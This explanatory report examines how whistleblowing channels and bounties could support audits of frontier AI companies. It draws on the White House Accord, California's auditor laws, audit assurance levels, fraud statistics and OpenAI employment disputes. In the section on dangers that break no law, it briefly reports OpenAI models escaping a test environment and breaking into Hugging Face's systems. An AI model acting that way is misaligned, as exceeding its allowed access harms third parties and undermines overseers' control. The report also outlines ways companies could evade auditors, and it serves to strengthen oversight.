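# Whistleblowing channels and whistleblower bounties as safeguards for audits of frontier AI companies

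## What are whistleblowing channels, whistleblower bounties and AI audits?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation by someone who works or used to work there, to a person or body able to act on it. It serves as a check on companies alongside inspections and audits, and some governments pay whistleblowers. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. In the autumn of 2026, several of them promised to let independent auditors examine how they keep their systems under control. Employees see much more than auditors, who see mostly what the company shows them. Whether employees' knowledge reaches an auditor or regulator depends on the channels available to them and on what they stand to lose or gain by reporting.

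### Whistleblowers and their channels

Suppose a mechanic at a bus company finds that her colleagues have been signing off brake inspections that nobody carried out. She is a whistleblower if she tells someone who can stop it, but not if she only complains to a friend. An internal channel is a route for her report inside the company, such as a safety hotline. An external channel leads outside the company, in her case to the transport regulator and in other cases perhaps to an auditor or a legislator.

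A mechanic's letter to a regulator is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her company to punish her for it. Protection usually depends on who reports, to whom and about what, so even a true and useful report may not qualify. The mechanic may be protected when she writes to the regulator but not when she gives the same facts to a newspaper. Punishing her for the report is called retaliation. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but the company might instead put her on permanent night shifts, sue her for breach of confidence or cancel shares she was due to receive.

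Disclosing hidden facts is also different from giving a public warning. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and began to speak about the dangers of AI, he added that Google had acted responsibly. He was giving a well-informed opinion and exposed nothing that Google was hiding. An engineer who showed that a company had skipped a safety test it claimed to have run would be making a disclosure. The difference matters for audits because an auditor can find out whether a test took place, but can do very little with an employee's view that the whole industry is moving too fast. Opinions and disclosures often come mixed. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous because of an unpublished test result has both an opinion and a hidden fact, and an auditor can investigate the test result.

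### Two kinds of bounty

A whistleblower bounty is a payment to a person whose report reveals a proven violation. The payer is typically a government, which often gives the whistleblower a share of the penalty it has collected. If the bus company paid a $2 million fine under a scheme that gave the whistleblower 20 percent, the mechanic would receive $400,000. She would receive nothing unless the authorities established the violation.

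A bug bounty, unlike a whistleblower bounty, is a payment a company makes, usually to outsiders, for reporting technical flaws in its own product. OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Rewards started at $200 for minor flaws, and in March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000.

Someone who finds a bug gives the company information it lacks and wants, while a whistleblower gives the authorities information the company already has and would rather keep to itself. A generous bug bounty is therefore not evidence of how a company treats employees who report misconduct. Nor could a company simply widen its bug bounty to cover its own concealment, because it would then be setting the rules, judging the claims and paying the rewards for reports that expose it.

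### What a frontier AI audit is

Companies have long let outsiders check their accounts, and the public relies on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the ledgers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed proposal for doing the same with AI. It defines a frontier AI audit as independent outsiders verifying a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

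The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse of AI systems (for cyberattacks, say), unintended behaviour by the systems themselves, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would cover the whole company, not only the products it sells, because a model can do harm before any customer has used it. An auditor would therefore want to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and the records of safety decisions, and to interview staff.

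Brundage and colleagues argue against simply making companies publish all this, because some of it is legitimately confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret. When they wrote, in January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Developers that gave assessors more access did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The best existing practice reached only the lowest of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

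Access has widened since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports. In October it began to receive access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The arrangement covers a team of six, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Anthropic's staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture with the team, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

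METR is more often called an "evaluator" than an "auditor", and the two terms overlap. Testing only a finished model falls short of what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. A team comes much closer if it also examines how the company trains and monitors its models and makes decisions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements.

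Its core is a set of four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. First, each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is roughly whether a model does what its developers intend). Second, an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. Third, the company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent board committee is to receive reports from these teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

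Under the audit clause, the auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended. A company could therefore pass even if its controls are too weak or it gives the public a false picture of what its models can do. The clause does not cover verifying a company's claims, which is half of the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In the fourth layer, the board committee is to hear from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, but the clause gives individual employees no way to bring a concern to the committee.

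The Accord also has no penalty for companies that fall short. Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories accepted that legislators might later turn its steps into law. For now, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and largely negotiate how.

The companies agreed to deadlines later, at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. According to the White House, as reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies,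 attended the meeting, but xAI is not on the White House's list.) An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are standards for judging the controls.

Two of the companies had named outside evaluators before the meeting. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's new access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier pledged to give them.

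### California's laws on AI auditors

California has gone further than the Accord in one respect, because its rules are law, but they bind auditors rather than the companies they audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the public cannot expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework". The headline is misleading because SB 813 states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to undergo an audit, and AB 1405 does not require this either.

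AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. The statute, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A purely voluntary check of a company's own safety promises might therefore fall outside this definition.

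Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they examine. They may not audit their own earlier work, and an individual may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. A former employee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". This is probably the law's most useful provision against concealment, because if a company refuses access, the refusal should at least appear in the report.

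SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay such an organisation at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. Companies have only a modest incentive to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers on site at frontier AI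 companies.

AB 1405 also protects some whistleblowers. An audit firm's employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the firm is breaking the statute's rules may tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or use a reporting page that the state agency must set up. The firm may not prevent this by contract or retaliate, so the report is a protected disclosure through an external channel. An engineer at the AI company who notices the auditor breaking the rules may use the same page, which is open to any natural person, but AB 1405's ban on retaliation applies to the auditor, not to the engineer's employer. The engineer would have to look for protection in other law, such as California's SB 53 of 2025, which covers certain reports of serious risk made by AI companies' staff.

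### Why an auditor needs insiders

An auditor depends on what it is shown. It can list the documents that a company refused to hand over, but not the ones it never heard of. Even what employees tell it may be hard to use. Under Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which thezvi reproduces, Apollo may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer who ran the missing test, or sat in the meeting that cancelled it, already knows about it. If employees like her have a safe way to report and enough incentive to do so, hiding something from the auditor becomes riskier even if hardly anyone ever reports, because the company has to consider that anyone who knows might.

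The more employees who know of a buried test result, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose that 50 employees know and that each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 0.5 percent, the figure drops to about 22 percent. These inputs are invented, and assuming independence makes the estimates too high, since colleagues who fear the same employer tend to keep quiet together. A company can also reduce the chance of a report by telling fewer people. If only five know, at 2 percent each, the chance is about 10 percent. But the engineers who aren't told may need the result to do their work.

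## What can insiders reveal that an audit misses?

How much an audit misses depends largely on how deep it goes. A team that tests one model for three weeks will overlook things that a team with years of access would find. Brundage and colleagues based their four AI Assurance Levels on this difference. For each level, they list what auditors could find and what they would miss, which shows fairly precisely where an employee's report would be valuable.

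### What auditors can see at each level

The most important distinction is between honest error and deliberate deception. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but auditors seriously try to catch a company that is deceiving them only at AAL-3 and AAL-4. The costs below are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditors take on trust |
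|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
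| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has a wholly new way of evading the checks or knows a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors examine a single AI system, mostly from the outside. They send it questions through an API (the interface that customers' software uses), test several versions of the model with the safety filters on and off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up under standard tests, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, but they would miss a second system that the company kept secret, or anything else it intentionally concealed.

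An AAL-2 team also sees part of the system's inner workings, along with samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and its safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). It reruns some of the company's own tests and asks staff in several departments how they make decisions in practice, so it can catch a company that reported only its favourable results. It would still miss undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, and problems in areas it did not sample.

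At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything in the company. They have full access to the models, may interview all relevant personnel and can read internal communications about safety as they are written. They also track how the company uses its computing power, a practice called compute accounting, and with good enough records they would notice a major undeclared training run. A company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

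AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, and its standard of proof comes from arms control. Several independent teams carry out unannounced inspections, use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-2 might become achievable by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, the last two only if large investments began soon. METR's new access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1 in some respects but excludes details of model architecture, so it falls short of AAL-3. The auditors whom companies promised to hire by 31 December 2026 will therefore probably work at a level where they have to assume that the company is not lying to them.

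Auditors may also have reasons not to press the companies they audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year risks losing that work by being difficult.

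An audit can mislead even if everybody is honest. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. Suppose auditors test a company's public chatbot and find it well controlled, while the company's own researchers use a version with fewer filters and much wider permissions. The finding is true but reveals little about the riskier version. The company may also loosen a filter the week after the test, so that the finding is out of date before anyone reads it. Or it may secure the public product well but poorly protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure test results mean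 much outside the settings of the test.

An engineer who uses the internal version every day would know that the auditors had tested the wrong one, and could tell them so without accusing anyone. This is probably the easiest kind of report for an employee to make, and it could be one of the most useful.

### Where the proposal puts whistleblowers

Insiders have only a small place in the proposal. In a passage on omission and selective disclosure, Brundage and colleagues list ways to find out whether a company has withheld or doctored information: compute accounting, random samples of logs, comparisons of public documents with private ones, protected whistleblowing channels for employees, and whistleblower bounties. They intend all of these for the highest levels of assurance. Their summary of audit methods includes bounties only at AAL-4, as rewards for disclosing theft or "unaccounted compute",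 meaning computing power whose use the company has not declared to its auditors.

Reporting channels, at least, seem more useful at AAL-1 than at AAL-4. An AAL-4 team already has surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs, and an employee's report would add comparatively little to them. An AAL-1 team has little besides the company's own statements, so a single message from an engineer could change its conclusion. A reporting channel is also cheap and needs no new technology. A small team with three weeks and no right to look at other systems could not follow up most of what it heard, but it could refuse to sign a conclusion that it had reason to doubt.

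Staff interviews, which take place even at AAL-1, do not fill this gap. The auditor has to know whom to ask and what to ask about, and the company will usually know who was interviewed. A whistleblowing channel lets insiders report what they know without waiting to be asked.

The passage cites one source on bounties, Grunewald's *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025). The article is about smuggling, chiefly of AI chips, and does not discuss audits of AI developers. Grunewald supports a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would give a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalty for an export violation. The potential whistleblowers work for exporters, server manufacturers, resellers and data centre operators.

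Such a scheme pays the whistleblower a share of a fine, so it depends on an offence that carries one. The US government can fine an exporter up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so a report of a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. A company that tones down a test report may owe no fine. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without necessarily breaking any law, in which case there would be no penalty to share. Grunewald's argument therefore applies to AI audits only where the law punishes what the company has concealed.

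### What staff could know, and which staff

What employees could add to an audit depends a good deal on their jobs.

Insiders could reveal a large training run that the company hid from its auditors. Such a run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so the engineers who schedule work on the computing clusters would see it, and so would the finance staff who check the bills for rented servers. The researchers who later use the model would know that somebody had trained it. An AAL-2 auditor gets records of how the company allocates its computing power, but the company supplies them, and a run booked under another project's name would look ordinary.

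Softened test results are harder to spot because the published figure can be true. Suppose a model gives useful help with a dangerous biology task in 12 attempts out of 100. The company reruns the test with less persistent questioning, gets 3 out of 100 and publishes that. An auditor who repeats the second test will confirm the result. The engineers who ran the first test know about the higher figure, and so do the staff who drafted the safety report and saw the number change between drafts.

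Records of a release decision may show only that a committee approved the release. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that the company followed its procedure without learning that management had replaced a committee member who objected. The safety lead who asked for a delay and the product manager who got approval anyway would know this, and perhaps so would a lawyer or whoever took the minutes.

Security staff, on-call engineers, customer support and misuse investigators learn of incidents through their work. If a manager files a serious incident as a routine bug, it may never appear on the list auditors receive. Theft is an obvious candidate for misfiling because it is embarrassing and outsiders may never notice it. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier AI companies that have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they think there are probably many more cases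 that are not public.

An employee who sees one of these facts can recognise that the company has concealed it only if they also know what the company told the auditors. The cluster engineer who knows about the training run may never have seen the declaration that omits it, and the compliance officer who wrote the declaration may know nothing about the cluster, so neither has a reason to report anything. A company could largely solve this problem by letting all technical staff read what it declares to its auditors. Auditors could ask for this as a condition of their work, and a refusal would also be informative.

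Employees can be wrong. For example, an unexplained job on the computing cluster may be a confidential project that the company has declared to its auditors. A report is therefore best treated as a lead, but leads are very useful to auditors who can examine only part of a company. If auditors pick 10 of 200 internal systems at random and one of the 200 has a serious problem, they have a 5 percent chance of picking it. If an employee names that system, the auditors can examine it directly.

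### What the fraud figures show

Supporters of whistleblowing often cite figures on fraud. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, write that whistleblower protections expose 40 percent of fraud in other industries, while internal audits find 16.5 percent. Their source, Katyal's law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), attributes nearly 40 percent of initial detections to "employee tips".

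The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, internal audit 15 percent, management review 13 percent and external audit at most 3 percent.

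However, only 55 percent of the tips in this survey came from employees, while customers supplied 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Employee tips therefore uncovered about 24 percent of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), or somewhat more if employees also sent some of the anonymous tips. That is still well above the share found by internal audit, but far below 40 percent. The figure also includes tips from people whom no whistleblower law covered, so it does not measure what legal protection achieves, although Ganz and Koch's wording suggests that it does.

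The tiny share of cases detected by external audit is not a success rate, because some of these companies may have had no external audit, and in others a tip may have come first. External auditors also look mainly for errors large enough to distort the accounts, whereas 90 percent of the cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. The frauds that external auditors did find typically cost more than twice as much as those found through tips.

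A more basic reason to doubt that the figures carry over to AI safety is that ACFE defines occupational fraud as personal enrichment through the misuse of an employer's resources. The employer is therefore the victim, and reporting the fraud helps the company. Among whistleblowers who went to a person instead of using a formal reporting mechanism, 32 percent went first to their direct supervisor. That makes sense if the supervisor would want to know, but much less if the supervisor ordered staff to alter a test report.

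In the survey, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Financial statement frauds, perhaps the nearest equivalent of a falsified safety report, lasted 24 months. But ACFE counts the organisation as the victim in all these cases. Frauds that companies commit against outsiders, which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales have studied, are a closer match.

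AI auditors are also less likely to get tips from customers and vendors, who may notice missing goods or an odd invoice but would see no sign of a hidden training run. The reports auditors do get would be more open to dispute. Most people can recognise theft, but it takes an expert to tell whether making a test gentler was a reasonable correction or a way to hide the result, and experts may honestly disagree.

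Finally, the survey includes only frauds that somebody discovered. Collections of whistleblower cases have a similar limitation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to study whistleblowers' motives and how reporting unfolds. Every case has a whistleblower, so the collection cannot show how many people knew something and kept quiet. Nobody has measured that at AI companies either, so any estimate of how likely an employee is to report has to start from an assumption.

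### How many people have to know

The earlier example of 50 employees who know of a buried test result follows a general formula. If n people know and each independently has a probability p of reporting, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about a problem independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent with 20 people and 23 percent with five. For five people to match the 64 percent, each would need about a 19 percent chance of reporting, nearly four times as high. Better protection or a bounty might achieve that, but it is a large increase to need just to offset the company telling fewer people.

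A secret is more likely to come out the longer people have to keep it. If each person has a 5 percent chance per year of revealing it, the probability that at least one of five people does so within three years is about 54 percent. But an AAL-1 audit is over within months, and a report that arrives two years later may concern a model that the company has already replaced.

These results are too optimistic if the witnesses share the same fears. The more the decision to report depends on the company rather than the individual, the less extra witnesses raise the chance of a report. Suppose half of all companies are fairly safe places to speak up, where each witness has a 9 percent chance of reporting, and in the other half the chance is 1 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but with 20 witnesses the chance of at least one report falls from 64 to about 52 percent. In a more extreme case,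 nobody at nine companies out of ten would ever report, while each witness at the tenth has a 50 percent chance. The average is again 5 percent, but the chance of at least one report is only about 10 percent, and adding more witnesses hardly changes it.

People may also keep quiet because they expect a colleague to speak. Suppose each of 20 witnesses is 5 percent likely to report, but each witness in a group of five feels four times as responsible and is 20 percent likely to report. The chance of at least one report from the smaller group is then 67 percent, slightly higher than from the larger one. This effect may not hold in practice, because the company can more easily work out who talked when the group is small. A person who knows that suspicion will fall on only three people may well stay silent.

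AI companies have a good reason to keep groups small and separate, since limiting who can see valuable trade secrets and model weights is a standard defence against theft. Auditors who check a company's security will probably recommend more separation. But separation also reduces the number of possible witnesses, because fewer people see a test result and even fewer also know what happened to it afterwards. Auditors should bear this in mind when they praise a company for its tight internal secrecy.

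Automation also makes a report less likely. If one researcher with a group of AI agents can do the testing that used to take a team of 20, the number of people who see an awkward result drops from 20 to one, and the chance of a report drops from 64 percent to 5 percent. That researcher may also be senior and have a large stake in the company. The agents leave logs, which can be better evidence than anyone's memory. But the company holds the logs, and until auditors have the tamper-evident logs that AAL-4 requires, they have to know that a log exists before they can ask for it.

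An AI agent that ran the test might in principle report the result itself, but two leading developers have decided for now against letting their models do so on their own initiative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, on the grounds that their judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, likewise listed whistleblowing in 2025 among the goals a model must not adopt on its own. Anthropic's constitution does allow Claude to raise concerns through a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so has approved it. A company could therefore authorise its agents to report discrepancies to its auditor, and an auditor could make that a condition of taking the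 job.

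## What keeps AI company employees from reporting?

An engineer who reports a concealed test result could lose her job, her shares in the company and perhaps her career in a small industry. She has to weigh those risks against the chance that anyone would act on her report. Several disputes since 2024, most of them at OpenAI, illustrate these pressures.

### Contracts and equity

AI companies pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to own it. Employees who leave normally lose only their unvested equity. But OpenAI once required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity, a policy that became public in May 2024, according to The Information.

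Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher whose work at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement, which would have bound him for life. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. It made up 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) recalled that he had resigned partly to speak more freely about the industry, and signing would have defeated that purpose. AIWI also repeats a claim from the online forum LessWrong that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees.

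OpenAI backed down after media coverage and has since removed the policy. A related dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders complained that the company's secrecy agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

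The exit terms changed only because they became public, and that required someone willing to risk most of his family's wealth. People who have promised not to criticise a company can hardly complain publicly about the promise, so such a clause can stay in use for a long time before outsiders hear of it.

Dismissal remains expensive even without the clause. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer points out that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. For example, an engineer who has $3 million in unvested equity and thinks that reporting a problem carries a 10 percent risk of dismissal would face an expected loss of $300,000, before counting her salary or the trouble of finding another job.

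Secrecy agreements can silence people even if no court would enforce them. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, interviewed officials from four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage reports. They explained that courts will probably not enforce very broad wording, but employees may not know this and may fear breaking the agreement. Finding out whether an agreement is enforceable can mean paying a lawyer, and two of the specialists said this cost also deters people from reporting.

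GAO collected expert opinion and did not survey employees, so its finding doesn't show how many people keep quiet for this reason. The mechanism is still plausible and helps explain the July 2024 dispute. An employee who thought she needed OpenAI's permission to call a regulator would probably not have called, whatever the company intended.

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad secrecy terms kept them from speaking about the risks they saw, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help. Such law protects people who report rule-breaking, but many of the dangers they feared involved no violation. An employee who told outsiders about such a danger could therefore breach their contract and have no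 whistleblower protection.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had noticed the weakness beforehand and told a government body, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected her, because a badly secured test environment is not obviously illegal. After the break-in, she could have reported an incident, and possibly a crime, but it would have been too late to prevent it. California's SB 53 has closed part of this gap for the most serious risks.

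Whether employees are protected can depend on the words they use to report a concern. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AIWI founder Karl Koch described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. The employee happened to have used the word "fraud" in emails to managers, which suggested a crime and so allowed them to invoke whistleblower protection. Koch said Google tried to have the case thrown out, failed, and settled. An employee who had written "misleading" instead might have had a much weaker case.

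Employers reasonably object to protecting every warning. If any employee who thought a project was dangerous could release internal documents, a company could not keep trade secrets or settle internal disagreements. The letter's signatories partly answered this objection by asking for an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A confidential report to a regulator poses much less risk to a company than a leak to a newspaper.

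### Dismissals with disputed causes

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Frank Landymore in Futurism. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*). She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...".

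Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, add that she had raised concerns about child safety, and they see her dismissal as a message to the remaining employees. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. But employees who cannot see the full evidence may draw the same lesson from a justified dismissal as from a retaliatory one.

The timing of a dismissal alone proves little about whether it was retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses 5 percent of its staff each year for ordinary reasons. Of 100 employees who raise safety concerns, about five will lose their jobs within a year even if nobody retaliates. If managers dismiss another five in retaliation, nobody can tell from the dates which of the ten dismissals were retaliatory. An independent review of every dismissal that follows a safety complaint would protect employees from retaliation and honest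 managers from suspicion.

By November 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede whistleblowers but only five over retaliation, according to GAO. One reason may be that contract wording is easier to prove than an employer's motive.

The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who worked on controlling future AI systems, is similarly unclear. OpenAI reportedly dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Koch understands that the company penalised him partly for taking security concerns to the board, and the two accounts could both be true. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that when New York City councillors asked in October 2026 about other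 researchers OpenAI had dismissed over alleged information-sharing, an OpenAI official replied that she did not know the reason.

Retaliation can also continue after people leave. One specialist told GAO that potential whistleblowers may expect some trouble at work but fear blacklisting more, because it shuts them out of their field. AIWI's collection of cases includes Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

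### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The AI cases are too few to show what usually happens to whistleblowers. Beri and Baker looked for patterns elsewhere by drawing 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit, and the other from Wikipedia. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reporting process.

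Many of the results are ranges because the sources were sometimes unclear. For example, there was clear evidence of retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases (57 percent). If retaliation also occurred in all the unclear cases, the share would be 67 percent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | Probable effect of sampling famous cases |
|---|---|---|
| The whistleblower had a moral motive | At least 87% | Uncertain, perhaps too high |
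| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Too high, because punishment attracts attention |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% | Much too low, because anonymous people seldom become famous |
| The first report was internal | 50% | Too low, because problems solved internally seldom become news |
| The last report was external | At least 83% | Too high, for the same reason |

Beri and Baker make the argument about anonymity themselves, but the other entries in the right-hand column are inferences from the same bias. The cases a collection includes depend heavily on where one looks. When AIWI's staff searched specifically for concerns about AI safety, they found 16 cases from a single year in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists, along with six named whistleblowers from a longer period. Neither collection can be used to determine what share of all whistleblowers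 want anonymity.

The sample is also small. Even if the two lists were representative of all whistleblowers, retaliation in 17 of 30 cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent.

The movement from internal to external channels is probably real, although the exact percentages are unreliable. Beri and Baker cite a separate study of British whistleblowers that found the same pattern without relying on famous cases. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations, which suggests that internal reports are more common than the sample implies. An auditor who hears from an employee may therefore be hearing a complaint that management has already received and ignored. It would make sense for the auditor to ask the employee whom she told first, and then ask the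 company for its record of that conversation.

Among people in the sample who reported, at least 43 percent had to overcome a fear of retaliation, at least 47 percent faced social pressure, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act. Because the sources often lacked information on these points, the true shares could be as high as 83 percent for both fear of retaliation and doubt about action. Colleagues who stayed silent may well have found these obstacles harder to overcome, but the data on them were too sparse to publish.

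The whistleblowers often had other motives alongside moral ones. At least ten of the 30 also had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. An auditor would therefore be wrong to dismiss a report because its author is angry with the company. The small number with financial motives doesn't show that money has little effect, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. In a separate study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had brought qui tam suits, and so stood to gain a share of the money recovered, the main motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. Half of them reported stress-related health problems.

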